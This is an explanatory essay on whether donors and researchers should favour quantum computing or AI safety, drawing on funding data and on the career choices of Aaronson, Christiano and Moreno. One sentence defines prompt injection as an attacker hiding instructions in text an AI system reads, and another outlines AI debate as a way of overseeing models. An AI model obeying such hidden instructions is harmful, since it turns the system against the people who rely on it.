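- Google, IBM and Microsoft already knew about the possible benefits for AI, medicine and fertiliser, so a donor's money was unlikely to add much. Sevilla also doubted that anyone should want to speed up AI.
- Governments and industry seemed to be paying for enough research on new encryption. Sevilla thought getting organisations to adopt it was the bigger bottleneck.
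- Start-ups and armed forces already funded quantum key distribution, which uses quantum signals to share secret keys. Sevilla considered it impractical for most users because it needs expensive special equipment.
- Quantum computers might help physicists understand basic laws, but he did not think that work was urgent.

Sevilla therefore advised donors, with only weak confidence, not to make early grants for research on quantum computing itself. He also recommended against choosing a quantum career for philanthropic reasons. He thought most of the work depended on unanswered questions, had little bearing on the problems donors cared about, or already had enough support from governments, companies and universities. He expected that there would be enough existing quantum researchers for the exploratory work he did recommend.

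That exploratory work was small. He suggested about 100 hours on forecasting when quantum computers would arrive and whether governments could regulate them, and ten hours on whether quantum computers might help design better computer chips. He was moderately interested in how a sudden supply of quantum computing power might affect AI timelines. He also asked whether speeding up quantum computing would be good or bad overall and, if bad, whether the leading developers could be persuaded to invest less. A donor who funds quantum hardware needs to know whether faster progress is bad overall, because if it is, the funding would do harm.

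### What has changed since the report

Sevilla cited about 7,000 people and $1.5 billion for quantum technology in 2015, and 22,000 experts and $37.5 billion for AI in 2018. The two AI figures shouldn't be combined, because the money comes from a market forecast of spending on AI systems and the headcount comes from a separate survey of expert talent. Dividing the spending by the headcount gives $1.7 million per expert, which is not a plausible research budget.

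Quantum technology now has far more money, and its specialist companies alone employ more than twice as many people as he counted for the whole field. Both changes strengthen his advice against funding it. He later answered part of the question about timing in a forecast with Jess Riedel. NIST has published the encryption standards he was waiting for, so deployment is now the bottleneck, as he expected.

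Two other changes weaken his case. He expected the new encryption to prove as secure as the old encryption is against ordinary computers. The attack on HAWK and Anthropic's later work on structured lattices make that less certain, so research on attacks deserves more support than he thought in 2019. AI safety is also much less neglected than it was. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017 and another of about $40 million from effective altruists in 2019.

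Dividing his $1.5 billion for quantum technology by that $40 million gives a ratio of about 38 to one. The middle estimates for 2026 give 4.5 to one. The older figures come from different years and use a narrower definition of AI safety spending, so it is uncertain how far the ratio has really fallen. But AI safety has probably lost much of its advantage in neglectedness. A donor who agrees with Sevilla today has to rely more on the belief that AI safety is the more important problem, or that companies will pay for quantum computing without help.

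### Ten posts and 2,431 posts

*Can Quantum Computation be used to mitigate existential risk?*, a post written for a research fellowship in about 2023, argued the opposite, that quantum computing was clearly neglected. It based this on the EA Forum, which had ten posts tagged as quantum computing and 2,431 tagged as AI safety. The author proposed using quantum computing to analyse risks, develop drugs and vaccines, and fight climate change, but did not expect it to help much with AI safety.

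The count measures what members of one forum write about. Posts on AI safety outnumber those on quantum computing by 243 to one, although quantum technology receives about 4.5 times as much money. The author also cited a forecast that the quantum computing market would grow from $412 million in 2020 to $8.6 billion in 2027, which is hard to reconcile with neglect. Members may also have written few posts because they considered the subject and decided, as Sevilla did, that enough other people were working on it.

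A doctoral student in quantum computing replied to a post suggesting that quantum computers could plan routes for delivering medicines. The student said that the field already had plenty of funding and that effective altruists had no good reason to get involved. The student pointed out that planning these routes is ordinary shipping optimisation, that the known quantum speedup for it is only quadratic, and that shipping companies already know about quantum computing. The student also objected that the author had set out to show that quantum computing could reduce existential risk, rather than to find out whether it could.

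The student expected advanced AI and useful quantum computers to arrive at about the same time, and thought this counted against working on quantum computing. Even if both dates are right, whether they count against that work also depends on what each technology will do.

The student is right about funding for quantum computing as a whole, but a well-funded field can contain neglected questions. One is Huber's question of how Chinese and Western researchers could stay in contact, which companies have little reason to study. A fairer test would count everyone who works on that question, including people in foreign ministries and universities who never post on the forum. If there are 20, one more person increases that number by 5%, compared with at most 0.006% for quantum technology as a whole.

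### Whether governments could move the money

The US government spends about $1 billion a year on quantum information science, mostly through the National Science Foundation and the departments of Energy and Defense, according to *Quantum Information Science Landscape* (2025). The government treats AI and quantum technology as complementary more than competing. Both topped the White House's research priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). The president's June 2026 order on quantum technology, *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (Federal Register, 2026), justifies the spending by its benefits for innovation, growth, jobs and national security.

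In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent to give about $2 billion to nine quantum companies. FedScoop's *Commerce announces $2 billion in quantum computing incentives for nine companies* lists $1 billion for IBM, $375 million for GlobalFoundries and between $38 million and $100 million for each of the others. The money comes under a 2022 law to support the semiconductor industry, and the government receives a minority stake in each company. Ivezic's *CHIPS Act Quantum Equity* (2026) reports that D-Wave, Rigetti and Quantinuum each handed over shares worth their full $100 million award at signing, but about half of the cash depends on milestones. Officials could not easily give this money to AI safety researchers, because most of them have no factory to build and no shares to sell.

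The Department of Energy's money looks easier to move. Its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would plan how to combine the two technologies with supercomputers. But if the office's managers cut quantum projects, they would probably spend the money on scientific uses of AI, which would help build AI systems rather than make them safer.

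The 2027 budget request would cut the National Science Foundation's basic research on both technologies, by 32% for AI and 37% for quantum, while increasing applied work at defence and energy agencies, according to the funding website Granted AI. A general cut to basic science therefore threatens a university safety researcher more than a quantum programme does. One American programme, AI Forge, does fund safety directly. The National Science Foundation runs it with the defence research agency DARPA, and it offers universities about $1.5 million per award for a year's work on subjects such as understanding and controlling AI models.

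The British government announced £2 billion for quantum technology in 2026, according to ITPro's *IBM wins biggest slice of $2bn US gov investment*. Its AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, an AI safety fund of over £27 million, according to Manifund. Companies and charities also contribute to the fund. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the quantum money covers several technologies and the institute also does its own research. One ministry oversees both areas, so moving money between them would be simpler than in the United States.

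Moving 1% of the quantum money, or £20 million, to the Alignment Project would increase its funding by about three-quarters. But researchers elsewhere can use British results, so world spending is the better measure of how neglected each field is. The same £20 million is about 1.3% of the middle estimate of world spending on AI safety and 0.3% of the middle estimate for quantum technology.

The European figures are less certain. In *Future-proofing the Quantum Europe Strategy for 2040*, a paper for the European Parliament, Pataki and d'Ambrosio (2025) give €1 billion from the EU and €6.2 billion from national governments for 2025 to 2030, but warn that their table only illustrates rough proportions. The €1 billion is the budget of a ten-year programme. They also give $50 million for South Korea for 2020 to 2025, while McKinsey counts $2.3 billion in South Korean announcements in 2023 alone.

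The EU contributes to AI safety largely through regulation. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies therefore bear much of the cost, and cutting a quantum grant would not make the law stricter.

### Should Europe specialise in quantum technology?

In *EU – behind China, US on AI, chips – should target quant tech* (2025), Soňa Muzikárová, an economist at the Atlantic Council, argues that Europe should give priority to quantum technology. She accepts that Europe is far behind the United States and China in AI and advanced semiconductors, but thinks it can still lead in quantum technology because of its research institutes, its precision manufacturers and the number of quantum engineers it trains. She thinks its main weakness is a shortage of private money to turn laboratory results into products, which drives start-ups abroad.

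She wants the EU to concentrate research on uses in medicine, cars and green energy, where she expects quick results. She also proposes a European version of DARPA to fund risky projects with military uses, and stronger protection against espionage and foreign takeovers.

Her case resembles an argument from comparative advantage, which depends on what a country gives up to pursue each technology. Suppose a billion euros buys Europe two units of progress in AI or three in quantum technology, while the same money buys the United States ten in AI or five in quantum technology. The United States is better at both, but it gives up two units of AI progress for each unit of quantum progress, while Europe gives up only two-thirds of a unit. If each specialises and they trade, both can have more of each technology.

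The argument works only if Europe can buy the AI it does not build. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown of its best models in June 2026 showed how quickly that access can end, and Muzikárová herself warns that Europe cannot rely on past alliances. A lead in quantum technology might give Europe something to bargain with. ECFR's *From niche innovations to global powerhouse* suggests a narrower version of her strategy, which would build on Europe's strengths in the lasers and cooling systems that quantum developers elsewhere need. That seems safer, because European suppliers can sell to the developers of whichever quantum computer design succeeds.

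The strength of Europe's position is also unclear. Pataki and d'Ambrosio count 32% of the world's quantum companies in the EU and 25% in the United States, but only 13% of the European companies are medium-sized or large, compared with 29% of the American ones. The EU holds about 6% of quantum patents, and ECFR says few EU institutions rank among the world's best quantum research centres. Muzikárová's most immediate military examples, such as navigation without GPS, depend on quantum sensors rather than quantum computers, so they are a poor reason to fund the computers.

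Her argument is about building AI, and Europe's weakness there does not show that it would be weak in AI safety. Safety researchers need skilled people and access to models more than they need giant data centres. Limited access does hold them back, as the audit team that could only converse with its model found, but European regulators can demand information from the developers of the most capable models. Private European funding for safety remains small. According to Manifund, the German investor Jan Beckers pledged €50 million over three to seven years in September 2026, which is at most about €17 million a year. European governments could match that yearly amount with little more than 1% of what Pataki and d'Ambrosio expect them to spend on quantum technology each year, and still pursue most of Muzikárová's plan.

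## How researchers with both options have chosen

Estimates of marginal value describe what an average newcomer would add to a field, but someone choosing a career needs to know what she would add. That depends on personal fit, or how well a job suits her skills, interests and circumstances. A researcher who would do excellent work in one field and mediocre work in the other may do more good in the first, even if an average person would do more good in the second. Few researchers have publicly explained how they weighed personal fit. The fullest account comes from Scott Aaronson, who has worked in both fields and asked his blog readers to help him choose between them.

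### Aaronson's leave at OpenAI

In June 2022 Aaronson took a year's leave from the University of Texas at Austin to work on the theory of AI safety at OpenAI. He kept 30% of his time for his students and for the university's Quantum Information Center, which he ran. Readers had earlier asked what it would take to get him to work on AI safety. Aaronson recalled in *OpenAI!* that he had asked for a technical question, even a small one, that he had an unusual angle on and might be able to answer. He said he had a terrible record at working on subjects merely because he felt he should. Jan Leike, a safety researcher at OpenAI, read the exchange and wrote to ask Aaronson whether he was serious.

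Aaronson had known about warnings of AI risk since about 2005 but kept his distance because he saw nothing useful anyone could do so early. The language model GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 changed his mind. Worrying about more advanced AI now seemed prudent, and researchers could test their ideas on real systems. He defended his long wait by arguing that hardly any research programme had succeeded for decades while mainstream scientists opposed it, though he admitted that this argument might be self-serving. Two years later, he wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that mostly avoiding the subject for 15 years now seemed a huge mistake.

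Aaronson specializes in complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. One project he considered was how a weaker agent can check the work of a stronger one. Complexity theorists had studied another form of this question for decades, and they know many problems for which checking an answer seems to take far less computing than finding one. Aaronson therefore had knowledge to offer AI safety that most machine-learning engineers lacked, although he did not yet know how useful it would be.

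### The question of December 2023

The leave grew to two years. Halfway through the second, in *Staggering toward quantum fault-tolerance*, Aaronson asked his readers whether he should focus on quantum computing or AI safety once his contract ended. He was completely convinced that AI would change civilisation more deeply and sooner than quantum computing, even if engineers eventually built fully fault-tolerant machines. But he felt he could correct almost anyone on Earth's misconceptions about quantum computing, which made him confident of his value in that field. In AI, he thought at least a thousand times more people understood everything he did, and he doubted that he could add anything unique.

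The thousandfold figure probably exaggerates how easily others could replace him. It is a guess at how many people could understand his work, and most of them were not offering to do it. Many were building more capable AI systems, and few were complexity theorists looking for problems in AI safety.

Personal fit also differs between jobs within quantum computing. When a reader suggested that Aaronson work on post-quantum cryptography, he replied that he had contributed to it 22 years earlier by proving a limit on how quickly a quantum computer can find two inputs with the same output. But he knew several dozen people with a gigantic head start on him in lattice-based cryptography. Testing the new encryption schemes may be the most useful quantum-related research for protecting data, but he would have been a poor choice to do it.

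### The replies

More of the readers who took a side recommended quantum computing than AI safety, which is unsurprising because many people read the blog for its explanations of quantum computing. Some of them also had a stake in the answer. Théau Peronnin of Alice & Bob, which builds cat qubits, told Aaronson he would be welcome at the company.

John Preskill, the Caltech physicist, thought Aaronson's work would benefit humanity more if he stayed in quantum computing, but gave no argument. He also asked which field would be more fun. Preskill is better placed to judge what Aaronson adds to quantum computing than what he could add to AI safety, so his opinion is good evidence for only half of the comparison. His question about fun matters because someone who works badly on subjects that don't interest him will produce less in a field he enters out of duty, however important the field is.

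Other readers appealed to comparative advantage. One wrote that Aaronson was better than most people at both jobs, but that many people could learn to do adequate safety work, while only a handful in the world could match him in quantum computing. Suppose an established quantum theorist can produce ten units of useful work a year in quantum computing or five in AI safety, while a recent graduate can produce one in quantum computing or two in safety. For each unit of safety work, the theorist gives up two units of quantum work and the graduate gives up only half a unit, so the graduate should move to safety first.

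The theorist does more good by following the graduate into safety if there is room for both of them and a unit of safety work is worth more than two units of quantum work. If there is only one safety post, she takes it from the graduate, who goes into quantum computing instead. That adds three units of safety work and loses nine units of quantum work, so her move does more good only if a unit of safety work is worth more than three units of quantum work. Comparative advantage can show who should move first, but how many should move depends on the value of the work and the number of posts.

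A different objection was that Aaronson had very little chance of redefining AI safety. The reader who raised it accepted that doing so might do far more for the world than incremental advances in quantum computing, but he thought the field was too immature for reliable results. He added that effective altruists often misjudge such probabilities. Suppose a major advance in AI safety would be worth as much as 1,000 ordinary quantum papers, and Aaronson would write 20 of those if he stayed in quantum computing. A 2% chance of the advance would be worth as much as staying. A 5% chance would be worth 50 papers and a 0.5% chance only five, and nobody can tell a 5% chance from a 0.5% chance for one person. The objection is a good reason to distrust a case for moving that depends entirely on a breakthrough, but it is weaker if the person would also train students and solve smaller problems along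 the way.

Others thought the immaturity of AI safety was a reason to enter it. One argued that work on its fundamental questions was still at an early stage and that few top theorists were doing it, partly because easier and better-paid problems were available. Another suggested that an outsider might make progress on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system reads, because more engineering had not solved it. A third thought that proofs of AI safety could easily look convincing but fail to describe the physical world, and that a quantum theorist would be good at spotting this.

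Aaronson's experience only partly supports these readers. He said in 2024 that he had identified a few suitable problems at the border of complexity theory and AI safety. But he also said that problems of the form "formalise this idea" were common, while precise conjectures to prove or disprove were much rarer. A theorist may therefore find few problems she can start on, even in a new field with plenty of open questions.

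A software developer made the clearest case for AI safety, arguing that one person's chance of helping to save humanity is tiny in both fields but much larger in AI safety than in quantum computing. He added that his argument assumed the two paths suited Aaronson equally well, which Aaronson doubted.

### When changing fields pays

Suppose a given amount of work does F times as much good in AI safety as in quantum computing, but a particular researcher would produce 1/G as much work there. A year in AI safety then does F/G times as much good as a year in quantum computing, so she does more good by moving only if F is greater than G. If F is 10 and G is 4, she does 2.5 times as much good by moving. If G is 20 instead, she does half as much.

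The headcounts in the previous section imply that F is between 5.5 and 15 for someone who gives both fields the same weight. F should be higher for someone who thinks AI safety matters more, and lower for someone who doubts that its methods work. The published figures give no information about G, so each person has to estimate it herself.

The time she spends retraining increases the F needed to justify moving. If her work will matter for N more years and she spends the first R of them retraining and producing nothing, moving is worthwhile only if F is greater than G × N/(N − R). The table shows how large F must be when G is 4.

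| Years in which her work will matter | No retraining | One year of retraining | Two years of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |

Two years of retraining hardly affect the answer over a full career, but they matter a great deal if AI will soon do most research. In November 2026, Aaronson wrote in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that many of the smartest people he knew expected AI systems to begin improving themselves, and the known world to end, within 12 to 18 months. Anyone who shares that view has no time to retrain for two years. But the view also makes safety work more urgent. This raises F, which favours people who can contribute to AI safety almost at once.

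A person also adds less if someone equally good would otherwise have done the job. Let s be the chance of this for the safety post and q the chance for the quantum post. Moving then pays if

(F/G) × (N − R)/N × (1 − s)/(1 − q) > 1

With F at 10, G at 4 and two years of retraining out of 20, the first two terms multiply to 2.25. Suppose the chance of an equally good replacement is 80% in AI safety and 40% in quantum computing. The last term is then one-third, the product is 0.75, and she should stay in quantum computing. If the two chances are swapped, the product is 6.75, and she should move to AI safety.

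This correction can be too large. The candidate a researcher beats to a safety post may find another safety post, and the field then still gains a researcher. The correction also applies only to posts that an employer would have filled anyway. A researcher who brings her own grant, or for whom an employer creates a post, displaces nobody. OpenAI approached Aaronson after reading his comment, so his post may well not have existed without him.

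### Aaronson's answer and what followed

The computer scientist William Gasarch had replied to the 2023 question with ten of his own, including whether quantum computing was nearing the point where people work harder and harder for less interesting results, how quickly Aaronson could catch up in AI, and whether he needed to decide at all. Aaronson eventually decided that he did not. In May 2024, when Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned, Aaronson wrote that he expected always to be mainly an academic. He did not want to speak for an organisation or censor himself about his main research problems. He planned to keep working on quantum computing but turn part of his research towards AI safety, recruit students for it and apply for grants.

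He had also found a kind of open problem that arises both in explaining what neural networks do and in designing quantum experiments that ordinary computers cannot match. On such a problem, a quantum theorist needs little retraining and may lose hardly any productivity, so G is close to 1.

In 2025, Aaronson announced in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* that Open Philanthropy was funding a group at his university to work on the theory of AI safety. Good Ventures lists the grant as $1.65 million over three years. Two doctoral students and several undergraduates had already started, and he invited other safety researchers to bring their theoretical problems to the group. He was still applying for grants in quantum complexity theory. If he attracts students who would otherwise have worked on something else, his contribution to AI safety includes part of theirs, which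 the calculation for a single researcher leaves out.

Aaronson expected theory to play a smaller role in AI safety than experiment, but he thought theory was worth pursuing because "we tried it and it worked" is a weak guarantee for a system that might be dangerous. He also said he had never been much of a software engineer and that without theory he could offer AI safety little more than moral philosophy or political advocacy. His value of G therefore depended heavily on the kind of safety work he chose.

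Scott Aaronson's best-known project at OpenAI shows how little control a researcher has over whether anyone uses the results. He designed a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that would let others detect text written by ChatGPT. OpenAI never deployed it, partly because it feared losing customers. Google DeepMind has since deployed a very similar watermark, though users have to apply for access to the detection tool. If DeepMind would have developed its watermark without his proposal, his work on the subject has had little effect so far.

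In 2026 AI systems began to solve the quantum problems on which Aaronson had built his career. By September, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, he no longer expected that anyone would ever again need him to prove a theorem. He also wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had warned about AI for decades, had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation. In October, as Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse*, OpenAI released an apparent solution to a problem that he and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007. The answer was the opposite of what most researchers expected. The same release settled a question Aaronson had cared about since 1998: how far quantum computers can cut the number of times a program has to consult its data for a broad class of yes-or-no questions.

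In November the start-up Physical Superintelligence announced that it had used an unreleased Claude model to prove a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had posed in 2009. The conjecture rules out large quantum speedups on yes-or-no questions about random data, and most researchers had not expected such speedups to exist. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson admitted that he did not yet understand the proof and was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. Later that month, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, he described a new theorem about quantum protocols that would have been among the year's best results in 2025, though he now had to remind himself that it had happened.

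These results weaken the argument that Aaronson should stay in quantum computing because so few people can do what he does. If he didn't prove a theorem, someone or something else is now much more likely to prove it. But AI systems can presumably prove theorems about AI safety too, so his advantage in proving theorems has shrunk in both fields. They may be less helpful in deciding what to prove. AI safety has many ideas that nobody has yet turned into precise conjectures, and Aaronson may contribute more by formulating them than by proving results himself. Nobody has tested this, and AI systems may soon be good at formulating problems as well.

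Aaronson's skill at explaining quantum computing has remained more useful. When the proof of his conjecture appeared, Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told 137,000 followers that it had ended hopes of quantum computers outperforming ordinary ones. Aaronson pointed out that the proof has no effect on Shor's algorithm or on the simulation of molecules. In April, as Ivezic reported in *Aaronson Warns*, Aaronson had also told organisations to replace their encryption without delay, because hardware experts now expected a code-breaking quantum computer by around 2029. Few people could give either message with as much authority. Bloggingheads.tv (2026) introduced him that November as a quantum computing expert and "former AI alignment researcher". The show chose that label, which doesn't fit well with a three-year grant he announced in 2025.

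### Paul Christiano's move

Paul Christiano, a former student of Aaronson's, had moved much earlier and more completely. As an undergraduate at MIT, he wrote a course project that became a joint paper on quantum money, a scheme for banknotes that nobody can forge because an unknown quantum state cannot be copied. According to Aaronson, Christiano then did a doctorate in quantum computing at Berkeley while working part-time on AI safety. He left quantum computing for full-time safety work, helped start the safety group at OpenAI, and later founded the Alignment Research Center, which tries to explain how neural networks behave.

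Christiano brought ideas from complexity theory with him to AI safety. In an interactive proof, a verifier with little computing power questions a much more powerful prover that it does not trust, and can confirm answers it could not have found alone. Christiano and his colleagues proposed a similar method for AI, in which two AI systems debate a question in front of a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's false claims. Aaronson credits Christiano with much of the influence that complexity theory now has on AI safety, and in 2022 described himself as following in his student's footsteps.

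For Christiano, G was evidently low. He also moved before he had an established career to lose, and his part-time work let him find out whether he was good at AI safety before giving up quantum computing. But he brought a knowledge of complexity theory with him, and many quantum researchers know little about it. A physicist who cools atoms with lasers would have much more to learn. Aaronson also called Christiano one of the best undergraduates he had worked with in nine years at MIT, and someone that able might have done well in almost any field.

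He was still prominent in AI safety in late 2026, when Mowshowitz recommended a set of his lectures and a long interview with him (*AI #196*, a weekly AI newsletter).

### Pablo Moreno's deliberation

Pablo Moreno, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on quantum computing and AI safety, faced the choice in spring 2022 as he finished a doctorate in quantum algorithms. In *Meditations on careers in AI safety*, he wrote that he could either retrain through a postdoc in AI safety or join a leading quantum start-up. The start-up would pay him well, which would let him donate to causes he cared about, and he could work remotely near his girlfriend.

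Moreno's family asked why a movement with so much money did not hire the world's best AI researchers to work on safety. He had heard many answers, including that senior researchers rarely change fields and that the problem did not interest them. He preferred the explanation that experts like problems concrete enough to make steady progress on, and cited a comment on Aaronson's blog as evidence. He concluded that the first priority was to break AI safety into small, well-defined problems. Aaronson, who had said he would need such a problem, joined OpenAI a few months later.

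One respondent thought the safety position would have the greater direct effect, but urged Moreno to count his own happiness explicitly. If he needed an altruistic reason to do so, the respondent added, it was that a field that seems to want only people willing to be miserable will put others off. The same respondent told him not to worry about taking the place of senior experts, since hiring him would not stop anyone from recruiting them too. Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, advised him to ask whether he would still be glad of the move if it only partly succeeded and he ended up advising others or directing funds. A third person would probably have chosen the start-up and donated to causes that needed money more. Moreno's friend and co-author Jaime Sevilla thought that earning money to donate was best left to people who could earn over $1 million.

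Another adviser suggested that a few exceptional people do most of the good in any field. A leading quantum company wanted Moreno and the leading safety organisations were not pursuing him, so he seemed more likely to be exceptional in quantum computing. Moreno agreed this was probably true. But he was about 95% sure that advanced AI would not use quantum computers, and he thought he could catch up quickly if it did. By his own values, the direct good he could do in quantum computing was therefore small, and F was very large. The calculation favoured AI safety even if he would be much less productive there.

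Moreno, who posts on the EA Forum as PabloAMC, announced on 9 April 2022 that he had chosen the quantum start-up, although a funder had approved a grant for his safety research. He turned the grant down reluctantly, mainly because his girlfriend could not leave Spain and he was happier with her than he would have been abroad. He planned to spend one day a week explaining research on causality to people in AI safety, and to try again for a full-time role later. In July 2024 he asked the forum about the counterfactual value of different AI safety professionals, which largely depends on how easily others could replace them.

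The calculation had no errors, but it measures only the good a person does for others. Moreno gave more weight to his life with his girlfriend than to the extra good he expected to do in AI safety.

### Researchers who left no account

Nobody seems to have counted the people who have moved between quantum computing and AI safety. There is no well-known case of a researcher leaving AI safety permanently for quantum computing. Aaronson began his doctorate in AI before switching to quantum computing, but AI safety was hardly a field at the time, and his return to the university in 2024 was only a partial move back. The lack of examples is weak evidence that people rarely leave AI safety for quantum computing, because until recently AI safety had few researchers who could leave, and someone who takes a job at a quantum company has little reason to write about it.

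Aaronson's and Moreno's accounts of their own choices, and Aaronson's account of Christiano, can show that a quantum theorist can find useful work in AI safety. They can also show what Aaronson and Moreno considered when choosing, but not how often the move succeeds. If 100 quantum researchers tried AI safety, five did influential work, and the other 95 went back without telling anyone, an outsider would see five attempts and five successes.

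The three men are also unusual in being theorists who already knew people in AI safety. Christiano was an outstanding student, and Aaronson was already well known when OpenAI sought him out. Moreno's position was more typical, but people mostly publish their reasoning when a decision is hard. A researcher whose skills clearly suited one field would have had no reason to ask the forum. None of the three can know what he would have achieved in the career he did not choose.

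A researcher who wants to estimate her own G can learn more from a trial than from these researchers' stories. Christiano worked on AI safety part-time during his doctorate, Aaronson went on leave without giving up his university post, and Moreno had done a summer internship in AI safety that led to a publication. A trial of a few months is a much smaller commitment than two years of retraining. To find out how often such moves succeed, someone would have to follow everyone who finished a quantum doctorate in a given year, including those who tried AI safety and left.
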